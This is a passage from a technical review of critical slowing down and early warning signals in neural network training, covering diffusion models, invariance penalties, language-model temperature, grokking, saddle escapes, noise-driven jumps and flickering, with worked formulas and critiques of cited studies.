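Data can slow training even when the network is not approaching any transition. In *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models*, Del Bono, Biroli and colleagues (2026) examined a case they could solve exactly. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, learns to turn noise into realistic examples. To do this, it has to learn a function called the score, which gives the direction in which a noisy example becomes more probable.

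The training examples came from a physics model of a field on a grid $L$ points wide. The model's effective mass, $m$, measures its distance from the critical point. At $m=0$, fluctuations extend across the whole grid, and simple simulation methods need about $L^2$ steps to produce an independent example.

Any such field is a sum of waves. If $k$ is 2π divided by the wavelength, the variance of a wave across the examples is $1/(k^2+m^2)$, so long waves vary far more than short ones when $m$ is small. A network with one linear layer learns each wave separately. When little noise has been added to the examples, the curvature of the loss for a wave is equal to that wave's variance. The longest wave, which has the highest curvature, therefore sets the highest learning rate at which training is stable. At that rate the shortest wave, which has the lowest curvature, takes the longest to learn.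 The number of steps in which its error falls by a factor of about 2.7 is

$$\tau = \frac{k_{\max}^2+m^2}{2\,(k_{\min}^2+m^2)}$$

With grid points one unit apart and waves along one axis, $k_{\max}=\pi$ and $k_{\min}=2\pi/L$, which gives these values:

| Grid width $L$ | Steps at $m=0$ | Steps at $m=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 12.5 |
| 32 | 128 | 17.5 |
| 64 | 512 | 19.5 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 20.0 |

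At the critical point, training time grows as $L^2$, where $L$ is the width of the grid. Away from it, training time levels off once the grid is much wider than the typical fluctuation. Del Bono and colleagues trained one-layer networks for 500 epochs on grids of several sizes, and the errors closely followed this theory. The slowing also affects generation. The error in the correlations of generated fields depended only on training time divided by $L^2$, so results for different grids and training times fell on one curve.

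Adding a second linear layer removes most of the slowing, although two linear layers can represent only the same functions as one. If both layers start equal, the product $u$ of their weights for one wave changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\eta u\,(1-cu)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the variance of the wave. The product settles at $1/c$. Close to that value, errors shrink at the rate $2\eta$ whatever the variance is, so all the waves have the same restoring rate. The remaining difference is how long each product takes to grow from its small starting value, and this time increases only as $\log L$. Del Bono and colleagues trained two-layer networks for 175, 200, 225 and 250 epochs on two-dimensional grids of width 16, 32, 64 and 128. Generated fields near the critical point were statistically indistinguishable from the correct ones.

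The speedup requires initial weights of about $1/L$, smaller than standard initialization methods would give. Adding more layers does not help, because the time for $n \ge 3$ equal layers grows as $L^{2-4/n}$, which is $L^{2/3}$ for three layers and approaches $L^2$ for very deep networks. With a single layer, well-tuned momentum reduces the growth in time from $L^2$ to $L$. Adam failed to reach the exact solution when applied to the weights on the original grid.

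The critical point in this study is in the data, and the researchers varied how far the data were from it. A one-layer network is slow from its first step and does not slow further as an event approaches. An experimenter who found high autocorrelation in such a run could mistake a property of the data for an early warning.

### A penalty that flattens the valley, and one that does not

Varying the strength of a penalty in the loss can produce critical slowing down in the weights themselves. Wang and colleagues work on invariant learning, which trains a model on data from several environments and penalizes it for using shortcuts, features that predict the answer in only some of them. Many penalties have been proposed for this purpose. To compare them, Wang and colleagues write the loss near the point where a shortcut disappears as

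$$F(w) = F_0 + \frac r2\,w^2 + \frac u4\,w^4$$

where $w$ measures how much the model uses the shortcut. If $r$ is positive, there is one valley at $w=0$ and the model ignores the shortcut. If $r$ is negative, the model settles in one of two valleys where it uses the shortcut. Gradient descent on this loss is the same pitchfork as before, up to the time scale, and it has a continuous transition at $r=0$.

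One class of penalty changes $r$. The shortcut then disappears completely at a finite strength $\lambda_c$, and the susceptibility and recovery time near that boundary grow as the inverse of the distance to it. In the simplest model of Wang and colleagues, the contribution of the feature to the prediction is the product of two weights. If $a$ is the predictive signal, $\mu$ the weight decay and $\gamma$ the sensitivity of the feature to the environment, then

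$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}$$

With $a=0.5$, $\mu=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the boundary is at a penalty strength of 2.4. At a learning rate of 0.03, a small push along the softest direction shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 21,000 steps when the penalty strength is 2.5, and in about 200,000 steps when it is 2.41.

Another class of penalty changes $u$ but not $r$. The shortcut then shrinks gradually as the penalty gets stronger but never disappears completely, and the recovery time stays finite. In the same simple model, the smallest curvature with this penalty alone is $2\mu$ at any strength, so the push would always take about 380 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size.

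Wang and colleagues tested the predicted boundary by varying the penalty strength and estimating where the shortcut vanished, without using the predicted value in the fit. The estimates agreed with the theory for several penalties of the first class. Nonlinear networks showed the same qualitative difference between the two classes, although the boundaries moved.

The second class is harder to warn of, because a model may gradually start or stop using a feature without the loss surface losing curvature in any direction. Slowing down also depends on how the experimenter adjusts the system, since two penalties aimed at the same shortcut can lead a model along paths with very different recovery times.

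### Slowing in generated text

In language models, critical slowing down can occur in the generated text rather than in the weights. The model picks one token at a time, and a setting called temperature ($T$) controls how random each choice is. At $T=1$, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

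Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated 10,000 texts at each of many temperatures with a Pythia model of 160 million parameters. They replaced each word with its part of speech and calculated how the correlation between proper nouns at two positions changed with the distance between them. At $T=0.4$ the correlation levelled off above zero, because the model tended to repeat itself indefinitely. At $T=1.6$ it decayed quickly. Near $T=1$ it fell slowly, roughly as the distance to the power $-0.2$.

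The test for a transition used the variance of the share of proper nouns in a text, multiplied by the length of the text. The same product of variance and size gives the susceptibility of a Boltzmann machine. Above $T=1$ the product levelled off as texts got longer, and below $T=1$ it kept growing in proportion to length. The same pattern appeared in larger models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, in models of five other languages, and in measurements of only the positions of spaces.

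After the first word of a generated text, the probability of a proper noun at each successive position settles towards a fixed value, and this takes more words near $T=1$ than at higher or lower temperatures. The weights do not change during generation, so this slowing is not direct evidence of how fast weights recover from a perturbation during training.

Nakaishi and colleagues repeated the measurements on checkpoints from training. At steps 0 and 16, the statistics barely depended on temperature. From step 128 on, the length-adjusted variance grew with text length at $T=0.6$, and its dependence on temperature resembled that of the finished model. The slow settling near $T=1$ also appeared after about step 100 of 143,000.

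This change in the output comes early in training, and the statistic rises when it occurs, not before. The change also does not indicate much ability. At step 128, most texts generated at $T=0.6$ repeated a single token. More complex repetition, with many different periods, appeared only around step 1,000.

### Grokking across 30 runs

Grokking is harder to classify than these cases because researchers have described it both as a continuous transition and as an escape from a metastable (temporarily stable) state. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, treat it as continuous. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They used half of all pairs for training, with the full training set at every step and strong weight decay. In all 30 runs, the network reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182.

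The main measurement was the sum of all the squared weights, and its variance across the 30 runs served as a stand-in for susceptibility. The variance peaked at epoch 118, and average test accuracy rose fastest 27 epochs later, at epoch 145.

This peak is not yet a usable warning, for a practical reason: someone watching a single run cannot compute it. Every run had a different random start and a different split of the data, so the variance compares 30 separate networks and does not measure one network's fluctuations around a stable state. Differences in timing could also produce the peak. If all the runs followed the same curve with slightly different delays, the variance would be about

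$$\left(\frac{dS}{de}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared weights, $e$ is the epoch and $\delta$ is a run's delay. It would be largest where the weights were changing fastest, whether or not anything was critical. All 30 runs grokked, so the experiment also gives no false-alarm rate.

Chen and colleagues argue for a critical point using exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a threshold. They obtained five exponents both directly, by fitting power laws to the measurements, and by adapting the renormalization group, a method from physics that merges neighbouring parts of a system and follows how the interactions between the merged parts change.

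Neurons in a layer have no natural neighbours, so Chen and colleagues placed them on a line, with strongly interacting neurons close together. They defined the interaction between two neurons as how much one neuron's weight norm alters the effect on the loss of changing the other's. They then merged adjacent pairs, which left 250 blocks, and compared the average interactions between near neighbours before and after. Repeating this for each of 13 epochs and 5 strengths of weight decay gave 65 points. A linear fit to these points gave two growth factors, 1.57 and 1.62. Standard formulas convert these factors into all five exponents, which differed from the direct estimates by 1.2% to 9.7%.

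That agreement is suggestive but has weaknesses. The line of neurons has only mild structure, since the closest 2.5% of pairs interact about twice as strongly as the most distant 2.5%. The direct fits also come from separate stretches of training. Chen and colleagues measure distance from epoch 145 and fit the falling variance between epochs 153 and 171, but the variance peaks at epoch 118, and a power law that diverges at epoch 145 cannot describe that peak.

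The experiments also measured the effect of size, using seven different moduli. Runs differed in the epoch at which test accuracy reached 50%, and the spread relative to the average epoch was proportional to the modulus to the power $-0.71$. Doubling the modulus would therefore reduce the relative spread by about 39%. The exponent is within about 3% of the renormalization estimate, but a larger modulus also gives the network a larger table of examples, which could make runs more alike for ordinary statistical reasons. The Boltzmann machine experiments are a stricter test because they check predictions of both the height and the width of a susceptibility peak.

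### Correlated neurons early in training

Another proposed transition happens within the first 100 or so iterations. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits and measured the correlation between the activities of each pair of neurons. They then built a graph by linking every pair whose correlation exceeded a threshold. The links multiplied quickly, formed one large connected cluster by around iteration 100, and then thinned out over the rest of the roughly 200,000-iteration run.

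Liu and Wang took their susceptibility from percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into a cluster that spans a system. The susceptibility peaked at the transition, as did the average number of links per neuron. They define the transition point by the end of the sharp change in overall correlation strength, so these peaks coincide with the transition and do not precede it. At the same time, the loss went from falling quickly and smoothly to falling slowly with strong fluctuations.

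The results on model size only partly fit a critical point. At the transition, the largest cluster grew in proportion to the number of neurons, as a critical point would require. But the transition faded in larger models, which stayed highly connected until the end of training, whereas finite-size scaling predicts a sharper transition in a larger system. The transition came earlier at higher learning rates and hardly depended on batch size, so gradient noise does not seem to set its timing.

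### Susceptibility in singular learning theory

Work on singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning that researchers now apply to neural networks, uses the word susceptibility for a different quantity. It measures how a trained model would respond to a shift in its data. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, use a definition that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025:

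$$\chi(h) = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb E_{w\sim p_h}\big[\phi(w)\big]$$

Here $h$ is a parameter of the data distribution, $\phi$ is usually the loss on some set of examples, and $p_h$ is a distribution over weights close to a saved checkpoint. The constant $n\beta$ controls how tightly this distribution concentrates on low-loss weights. To estimate the susceptibility, researchers take noisy gradient steps around the checkpoint and compute a covariance, much as physicists infer a system's response from its fluctuations.

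The resemblance is limited. This susceptibility can be positive or negative, and zero means that the small shift in the data would not change the average loss. A divergence is also not the sign to look for, because the noisy steps include a pull towards the checkpoint, as in the sampling runs on digit classifiers.

Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on data from a system that has its own critical point. The data were $16\times16$ grids in which each site is occupied with probability $h$, and they kept only grids where occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. They used values of $h$ from 0.35 to 0.6. On an infinite square grid with links between nearest neighbours, such a path first appears at $h$ of about 0.593, close to the top of this range.

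The susceptibility showed no peak there. It was negative below about 0.475, the average value of $h$ in the training data, and positive above it, and it approached zero at all values of $h$ as training continued. Hitchcock and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming equally good at all values of $h$. When they counted only the sites that must be occupied for the path to exist, the susceptibility was positive and fell steadily as $h$ increased. They took this to mean that the model learns more about connected paths from grids with a low $h$, and models trained on more of these grids learned to produce such paths sooner. The experiment could have hidden the physical threshold in any case, because a small grid blurs it and every training example already contained a path.

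In a second experiment, a transformer learned to simulate colliding grains. Here too the susceptibility marked a new ability, changing sign at about the time the model learned to handle collisions.

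## Plateaus, jumps between states, and flickering

A network can change abruptly without any stable state losing stability. It may have been drifting near a saddle point, which was never stable, or noise may have pushed it out of a minimum that had not become flatter. In both cases, theory predicts a sudden change with no critical slowing down beforehand.

### Leaving a saddle

Take one downward-curving direction at a saddle, with curvature $-\kappa$, and let $x$ be the displacement along it. The gradient is $-\kappa x$, so one step of stochastic gradient descent is

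$$x_{t+1} = (1+\eta\kappa)\,x_t + \eta\,\xi_t$$

This is the equation for a valley with the sign of the curvature reversed. The multiplier is now greater than 1, so displacements grow instead of dying away. Without noise,

$$x_t = x_0(1+\eta\kappa)^t \approx x_0\,e^{\eta\kappa t}$$

The displacement grows by a factor of about 2.7 every $1/(\eta\kappa)$ steps, which is the growth time.

Progress is slow at first because the gradient is proportional to $x$, which is still tiny, but the growth rate of $x$ stays constant throughout. If the escape is complete when $x$ reaches 10,000 times its starting value, it takes 9.2 growth times. The fall in the loss is proportional to $x^2$, so it is only 0.01% of its final size after half of that time and 1% after three quarters. With ordinary batch noise, the loss curve would look flat for most of the escape and then drop.

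Noise can start the escape even from exactly $x=0$. The typical number of steps until the displacement reaches a size $X$ is then about

$$\frac{1}{2\eta\kappa}\,\ln\frac{2\kappa X^2}{\eta s^2}$$

The wait depends only logarithmically on the noise variance $s^2$, so doubling $s^2$ shortens it by just 0.35 growth times. The lag-1 autocorrelation along the unstable direction is close to 1 from the beginning, as in any nearly flat direction, and there is no restoring rate that could fall.

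Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, studied a plateau of this type in a transformer with about 600,000 weights. Each six-character string in the training data had $K$ possible answers, and a two-character selector showed which one was right. The network first learned to give all $K$ answers equal probability and ignore the selector. Its loss stayed at $\ln K$, or 3.0 nats for $K=20$, for thousands of steps before dropping sharply to near zero.

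During the plateau at $K=20$, the largest curvature was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so the network was near a saddle. Any downward curvature was more than 500 times weaker than the largest upward curvature. Sahasrabudhe also measured the cosine similarity between successive weight displacements. It was about 0.04 on the plateau, close to that of a random walk, and jumped to about 0.8 when the loss fell. By the end of training, the smallest curvature had become positive.

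The curvature of −0.005 doesn't by itself explain the length of the plateau. At the learning rate of 0.001, it would give plain gradient descent a growth time of 200,000 steps, but the plateau ended after a few thousand. The experiment used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled Hessian, which Sahasrabudhe does not report.

The jump in cosine similarity came at the transition, so it gives no lead time. Sahasrabudhe got a much earlier signal by shuffling the selectors within a batch and recording how much the loss rose, which tests whether the network uses the selector. This signal appeared on average about halfway through the wait, and in one run at $K=20$ it appeared near step 2,750, roughly 6,000 steps before the loss dropped. But the test requires knowing in advance what the network is about to learn. Most of the results come from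 a single random seed per setting, and in settings with three seeds, the waits varied by 22 to 71% relative to their mean.

More gradient noise made the plateau longer. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened it from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. Batches of 32 needed 1.8 times as many examples as batches of 128 to leave the plateau, although batches of 512 also needed slightly more than batches of 128. The simple saddle calculation instead predicts that more noise slightly shortens the plateau. Sahasrabudhe suggests that batch noise acts mainly along the steep directions and makes it harder for the network to align with the shallow one. If the plateau were a valley surrounded by a ridge, more noise would have helped the network escape.

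### Jumps over a ridge

In a valley with a ridge, noise has to push the system uphill. Let $B$ be the height of the ridge above the bottom of the valley, $h$ the curvature at the bottom, and $k$ the size of the downward curvature at the top of the ridge. For weak noise of strength $\sigma$, the mean wait before a jump is approximately

$$\tau \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{hk}}\;e^{2B/\sigma^2}$$

Physicists call this the Kramers or Arrhenius law. The variance inside the valley is $\sigma^2/(2h)$, which does not depend on the ridge height $B$. For example, with $h=k=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.2$, the mean wait is about 138,000 time units when $B=1$ and about 930 when $B=0.5$. Lowering the ridge raises the risk of a jump almost 150-fold, but the variance stays at 0.1 and the autocorrelation does not change either.

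Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, argue that jumps caused purely by noise come without a usable warning, because the system behaves normally for a very long time and then crosses the boundary quickly. The average wait for a large excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. Moving the boundary from 3 to 4 times the noise strength makes the wait about 1,100 times longer but the excursion only about 26% longer.

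Variance and autocorrelation can rise while a system crosses from one stable state to another, and the ecologist John Drake had suggested using this to forecast such jumps. To test this, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population with two stable states and an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which has only one. From 20,000 records of each, they kept the few hundred with a large deviation and used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure the trend in variance and autocorrelation just before it. In both models, $\tau$ was skewed towards positive values. The pattern therefore accompanies large fluctuations in general, including those in a system with only one stable state.

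This matters for studies that select training runs because they changed suddenly and then look backwards for a rise. Such a sample is likely to show some rise even if nothing was building up. The review *Early warning signals* (2013) likewise concludes that shifts driven by noise may be impossible to predict.

The argument depends on the valley not changing. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a valley that gets narrower while the ridge keeps its height. If every horizontal distance shrinks by a factor of $k$, the curvature at the bottom grows by a factor of $k^2$ and the variance falls by the same factor. The stronger pull back to the bottom also lowers the autocorrelation. But because the ridge is closer, the mean wait before a jump falls by a factor of $k^2$ too. For example, halving the width quarters both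 the variance and the wait. If the restoring rate was 0.5 and measurements are one time unit apart, it also lowers the autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.14.

Variance and autocorrelation can fall as a system approaches collapse, which Titus and colleagues call critical speeding up. They simulated a population that dies out if it becomes too small and that loses territory to a competitor. Variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half while the risk of extinction rose, and none of the 5,000 simulated populations survived beyond 871 time units. Someone looking for critical slowing down would have wrongly concluded that the population was getting safer.

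A valley can get narrower and deeper at once, which makes a jump less likely, so falling variance can be a false alarm. These false alarms would be common in training, because sharpness often rises towards the edge of stability during ordinary progress. If the gradient noise is proportional to curvature, the variance would not fall, and the narrowing would be visible only in the autocorrelation.

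### Which networks have separate valleys

Whether a network can be trapped in a valley depends partly on its architecture. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. They added an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and pulls every weight towards zero. In the cases they solved, the loss separates into one part for each feature of the data. With uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, it is

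$$L(w) = w^{2n} - 2a\,w^n + n\beta\,w^2$$

where $w$ is the size of the feature's weight in each layer, $n$ is the number of weight layers, $a$ is the strength of the feature in the data, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

With two weight layers, the transition is again a pitchfork bifurcation. It is continuous and shows critical slowing down. The network does not learn the feature when $\beta$ is above $a$ and learns it gradually as $\beta$ falls below $a$. At the threshold, the restoring rate is zero, and a small weight decays as $1/\sqrt t$ instead of exponentially.

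With three weight layers, the weight follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2a\,w^2 - 2\beta\,w - 2w^5$$

The state $w=0$ now has a restoring rate of $2\beta$, which is positive for any penalty. For a feature of strength 0.8, the state in which the network has learned the feature exists only below $\beta=0.351$, and it has lower loss than $w=0$ only below $\beta=0.295$. A network that starts at zero can stay there at every positive penalty strength, while one that has already learned the feature keeps it until the penalty reaches 0.351. This dependence on the network's earlier state is called hysteresis.

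The formula also implies that critical slowing down would warn of forgetting but not of learning. The learned state disappears in a fold, so a slowly rising penalty would produce slowing down before the network forgot the feature. The unlearned state never loses stability, so there would be no slowing down before the network learned it.

Without the penalty, the traps become saddles. Ladewig and colleagues connect these saddles to the plateaus of networks that start with small weights and learn one feature after another. With three weight layers, early growth follows $dw/dt = 2aw^2$, so the Hessian at zero has no negative eigenvalue, and halving the starting weight doubles the time spent on the plateau.

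For language models, the closest theoretical result concerns the previous-token head, which induction heads depend on. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer that learns to copy the token before each position in random sequences. With standard softmax attention, which exponentiates the attention scores and makes them sum to 1, the favoured solution jumped from weak to strong copying at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, which skips the exponentiation, the network first learned to attend to all positions equally, through a continuous transition, and then shifted smoothly towards copying.

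Lavie and colleagues conclude that only the continuous transition should have precursors, because at the jump the old solution does not necessarily lose stability. They confirmed the softmax transition with Bayesian sampling and with ordinary Adam training. Their control parameter is the amount of training data, and they trained a separate network for each amount, so a single run that sees more and more data may not follow the same path.

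Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, looked for jumps in a nonlinear classifier of handwritten digits. They increased the L2 penalty in small steps and retrained the network to convergence after each step. Error jumped at five prominent points, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognize particular digits. Three networks with different weights jumped at the same penalty strengths.

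Their explanation is that the penalty adds the same positive amount to every curvature of the error surface. Where that surface bends downwards, the penalized loss can form two valleys with a saddle between them. To check this, they replaced the usual penalty with one that pulled the weights towards a point near one of the jumps. One curvature of the error, previously close to zero, fell clearly below zero just before the network reached that point. This may be a usable sign of an approaching jump. But they had to know where the jump was to choose that point, and they varied the penalty instead of following one training run.

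### Grokking as escape from a trap

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ersoy and Wiesner propose that grokking networks are trapped in the same way. They trained a linear network with three weight layers and 170 weights to learn two features. Starting from random weights, it learned both in about 10 epochs. Starting from a state with only the stronger feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. Starting from a state with neither feature, it took more than 10,000 epochs in total to learn both.

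The waits also followed the exponential law. Gradient noise acts roughly like a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner measured the wait at five learning rates, with 50 random seeds each, and found that the logarithm of the mean wait was nearly linear in the inverse of this temperature ($R^2=0.991$). The slope implied a much higher barrier than the one along the easiest path between the two states. They attribute the difference to the network's many other directions.

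In another run with only 25 training examples, the test error stayed above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell close to it. This resembles grokking, except that the training error never reached zero because a linear network cannot memorize noisy data.

In this account, the penalty strength and the restoring rate of the trapped state are constant during the wait, so the variance and autocorrelation should show no trend before the jump.

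There are reasons to doubt that ordinary grokking works this way. Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put the networks into the trap, and those that started from random weights, as grokking networks do, escaped it. The paper also reports the penalty strength in the trapping runs as 0.32 in some places and 0.03 in another. At 0.32, according to Ladewig and colleagues' formula, the trapped state is better than the state outside it, so training would not favor staying outside.

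The role of noise is also in dispute. Zihan Wang and Arthur Jacot argued in 2023 that in linear networks with an L2 penalty, jumps can only reduce the number of features. If the weights for a feature are zero in every layer, their gradient is zero on every batch, so batch noise cannot make the network start learning it. The trapped networks must have kept small nonzero weights for the feature.

The best evidence against this explanation is that the networks of Nanda and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues grokked without any batch noise, so batch noise cannot have ended their plateaus by pushing the weights over a ridge.

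### Telling the explanations apart

Other accounts treat grokking as continuous. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved a model in which a classifier has to place a boundary $b$ in the gap between two groups of points on a line. The test error falls continuously to exactly zero when the boundary enters the gap, and they classify this as a second-order transition with training time as the control parameter. Without regularization, and with training examples centred on zero, the boundary moves as

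$$b(t) = b(0)\,e^{-t}$$

Suppose the boundary starts at 2, the nearest training example is at 1, and the gap begins at 0.1. Training error reaches zero at time 0.69, but test error doesn't reach zero until time 3.0. The restoring rate is 1 throughout. So a transition can be continuous in the test error without any critical slowing down in the weights.

Another account compares grokking to a glass, which relaxes slowly towards equilibrium. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes this account as holding that the number of accessible states does not collapse between memorizing and generalizing, and that the training loss keeps falling. If so, there would be no bottleneck between the two for noise to overcome.

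In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used finite-size scaling to try to determine the type of transition. They trained transformers on addition modulo a prime number $p$, used $p$ as the system size, and varied the share of the addition table used for training. They measured how strongly a few directions dominated the network's internal activity at the end of training. The peak variance of this measure across 50 random seeds kept growing with $p$, as it would at a real transition, and a model in which the growth levels off fitted much worse.

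Bi and colleagues could not determine the order of the transition. They used the Binder cumulant, a ratio built from the fourth and second powers of the measurements, which typically becomes strongly negative when two states coexist. It turned negative at the two largest primes. But the 50 seeds formed only one cluster, when they should have formed two if the network could settle in either of two states. The measurements also come from finished runs with different amounts of data, so they do not show how a single network leaves its plateau.

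An experiment on a single network could do that. An experimenter would save a checkpoint on the plateau, start many copies with the same learning rate and different amounts of added noise, and time how long each takes to generalize. The explanations predict different results:

| What ends the plateau | Wait when the noise variance doubles | Spread of waits among copies | Fluctuations beforehand |
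|---|---|---|---|
| The valley flattens | Slightly shorter | Small, if noise is weak | Variance and autocorrelation rise |
| Escape from a saddle | Shorter by 0.35 growth times | About 1.1 growth times | High autocorrelation without a trend |
| Jump over a ridge | Far shorter, 148-fold in the example above | As large as the mean wait | No change |
| Steady drift, as in the boundary model | Unchanged | Small | No change |

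Noise needs to be added at a fixed learning rate, because a higher learning rate also speeds up ordinary descent. The spread of waiting times also helps show whether jumps happen by chance. The 30 grokking runs of Chen and colleagues all reached 99% test accuracy within 12 epochs of one another. If these had been chance jumps, the waits would have varied by an amount comparable to their average.

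A second experiment would test for hysteresis. Two copies would train with identical settings, one starting from memorizing weights and the other from generalizing weights. The experimenter would then raise and lower the weight decay. If the two copies switch at different settings, both states can be stable over a range of weight decay. If they follow the same curve, the transition is continuous or there is no transition. The sweep must be slow, because a network that lags behind the changing weight decay also gives two different curves.

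### What flickering looks like

Flickering is repeated switching between two coexisting states before the system settles in one. It requires noise strong enough to carry the system over the ridge between them in both directions, and it ends when the old state's valley becomes too shallow to recapture the system.

A simple model shows what the statistics should do. Let the system be at 0 in the old state and 1 in the new one. At each measurement it has a probability $a$ of switching to the new state and $b$ of switching back. It then spends a share $p=a/(a+b)$ of its time in the new state, and its statistics are

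$$V=p(1-p),\qquad \text{skewness}=\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\qquad \rho = 1-a-b$$

Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is. If the system jumps to the new state with probability $a=0.02$ per step and back with probability $b=0.18$, it spends 10% of its time in the new state. The variance is then 0.09, the skewness 2.7 and the autocorrelation 0.8. If both probabilities later reach 0.3, the variance rises to 0.25, the skewness falls to zero and the autocorrelation falls to 0.4. If both are instead 0.02, the autocorrelation rises to 0.96.

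*Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (2012), published in *Nature*, reports that variance rose while autocorrelation and skewness fell in records from a Chinese lake, beginning 10 to 30 years before the lake became eutrophic, or overloaded with nutrients. A mathematical model of the lake gave the same pattern. An alarm that requires variance and autocorrelation to rise together would not have gone off.

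Variance alone is a poor detector of flickering. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) compared simulated flickering with simulations in which only the noise grew and then shrank, running 300 of each kind for six systems. In most of the systems, variance distinguished the two no better than guessing. A neural network trained on 4,000 artificial records did much better, but it missed flickering in two body-temperature records from hibernating dormice. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also note that flickering does not precede every critical transition.

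### Candidates in training

Accuracy can swing up and down at a high learning rate, much as it would during flickering, without the network having two coexisting states. The network may be at the edge of stability, swinging across a single ravine, or its motion may be chaotic. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) compares learning rates of 0.01, 7.5 and 20 on handwritten digits, and argues that training is fastest near the onset of transient chaos. To check for two states, an experimenter could save the network at the peaks and troughs of the swing and continue training each copy at a low learning rate. The copies should settle into two different solutions if there are two valleys, but into the same solution if there is one ravine.

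Žunkovič and Ilievski found something closer to jumps between states when they trained a model to learn the rule of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update according to their neighbours. Sudden spikes in the training loss coincided with abrupt changes in the effective dimension of the model's internal representation. Some of these changes improved generalization and others harmed it. They don't show flickering, which would require the model to return to a state it had left.

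A statistical method that assigns each checkpoint to one of several states could reveal such returns. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used hidden Markov models, which explain a series as a sequence of switches between a few unobserved states. They fitted the models to 14 measurements of the weights, such as their norms and variances. They trained 40 networks with different random seeds on each task and followed each network's path through the states.

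On addition modulo 113, some runs went directly from state 1 to state 3, in which the network generalized. Others passed through state 2, or through states 5 and 2, and took longer. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs finish without visiting it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge more slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, all 40 runs followed the same path.

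Detours in modular addition differ from flickering because the run passes through the extra states only once, while a flickering run would alternate between the same two states. The method also divides any series into states, even one that changes smoothly, so finding several states does not show that the network could stay in each one.

None of these studies shows a network flickering before a lasting change, and nobody seems to have demonstrated it elsewhere. The best place to look would be a small network with a known trap, at a penalty strength where the two states have nearly equal loss. If Wang and Jacot are right that such networks jump only one way, they would not flicker either unless the experimenter added noise directly to every weight.

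## Warnings from fluctuations in the loss

The loss takes the least compute to monitor during training, and several proposed warnings use only fluctuations in the loss or accuracy. Some of these signals change long before the event, and others change during it. In both cases, the change may be unrelated to a falling restoring rate.

### Early oscillations and dropout

In 2023 researchers proposed a way to predict grokking from the first few epochs. Grokking occurs only at some training settings, and searching for them is slow because each trial run has to last long enough for the network to generalize. The researchers found that if the learning curve oscillates in a certain way early on, the network can be expected to grok much later. To detect the oscillations, they used the Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies, and measured the amplitude of the slow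 waves.

This signal appears well before grokking and predicts whether a run will grok, but not when. It doesn't grow as grokking approaches, so it can help someone choose settings but can't warn them during a run that grokking is near.

The oscillations are also weak evidence of critical slowing down, because slow waves in the loss can have other causes. Slow waves grow when a stable state weakens. In a steady record with lag-1 autocorrelation $\rho$, the slowest waves have $\left(\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^2$ times the power of the fastest, which is 9 at $\rho=0.5$ and 361 at $\rho=0.9$. But the loss usually falls steeply in the first epochs, and a straight downward line puts about 61% of its variance into the slowest wave that fits the window. Oscillations near the steep limit are another possible source, since momentum can make them slow.

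A 2025 proposal uses dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's neurons. The researcher tests the same checkpoint many times, with different neurons switched off each time, and computes the variance of the test accuracy. This variance peaks during grokking rather than before it.

A rough calculation shows why the variance of the test accuracy under dropout could hardly rise before the accuracy itself visibly does. Suppose that test accuracy $A$ is an S-shaped (logistic) function of how well the network has learned the general method, and that dropout shifts that by a random amount. The variance of the accuracy is then proportional to $A^2(1-A)^2$. It is about 640 times larger at 50% accuracy than at 1%, and reaches ten times its 1% value when accuracy is about 3%.

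### No direct test of the classical prediction

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the variance or lag-1 autocorrelation of the loss or the weights rises within a single training run before a sudden change, as the classical theory predicts. The grokking study by Chen and colleagues comes close, but it measures variance across 30 separate networks.

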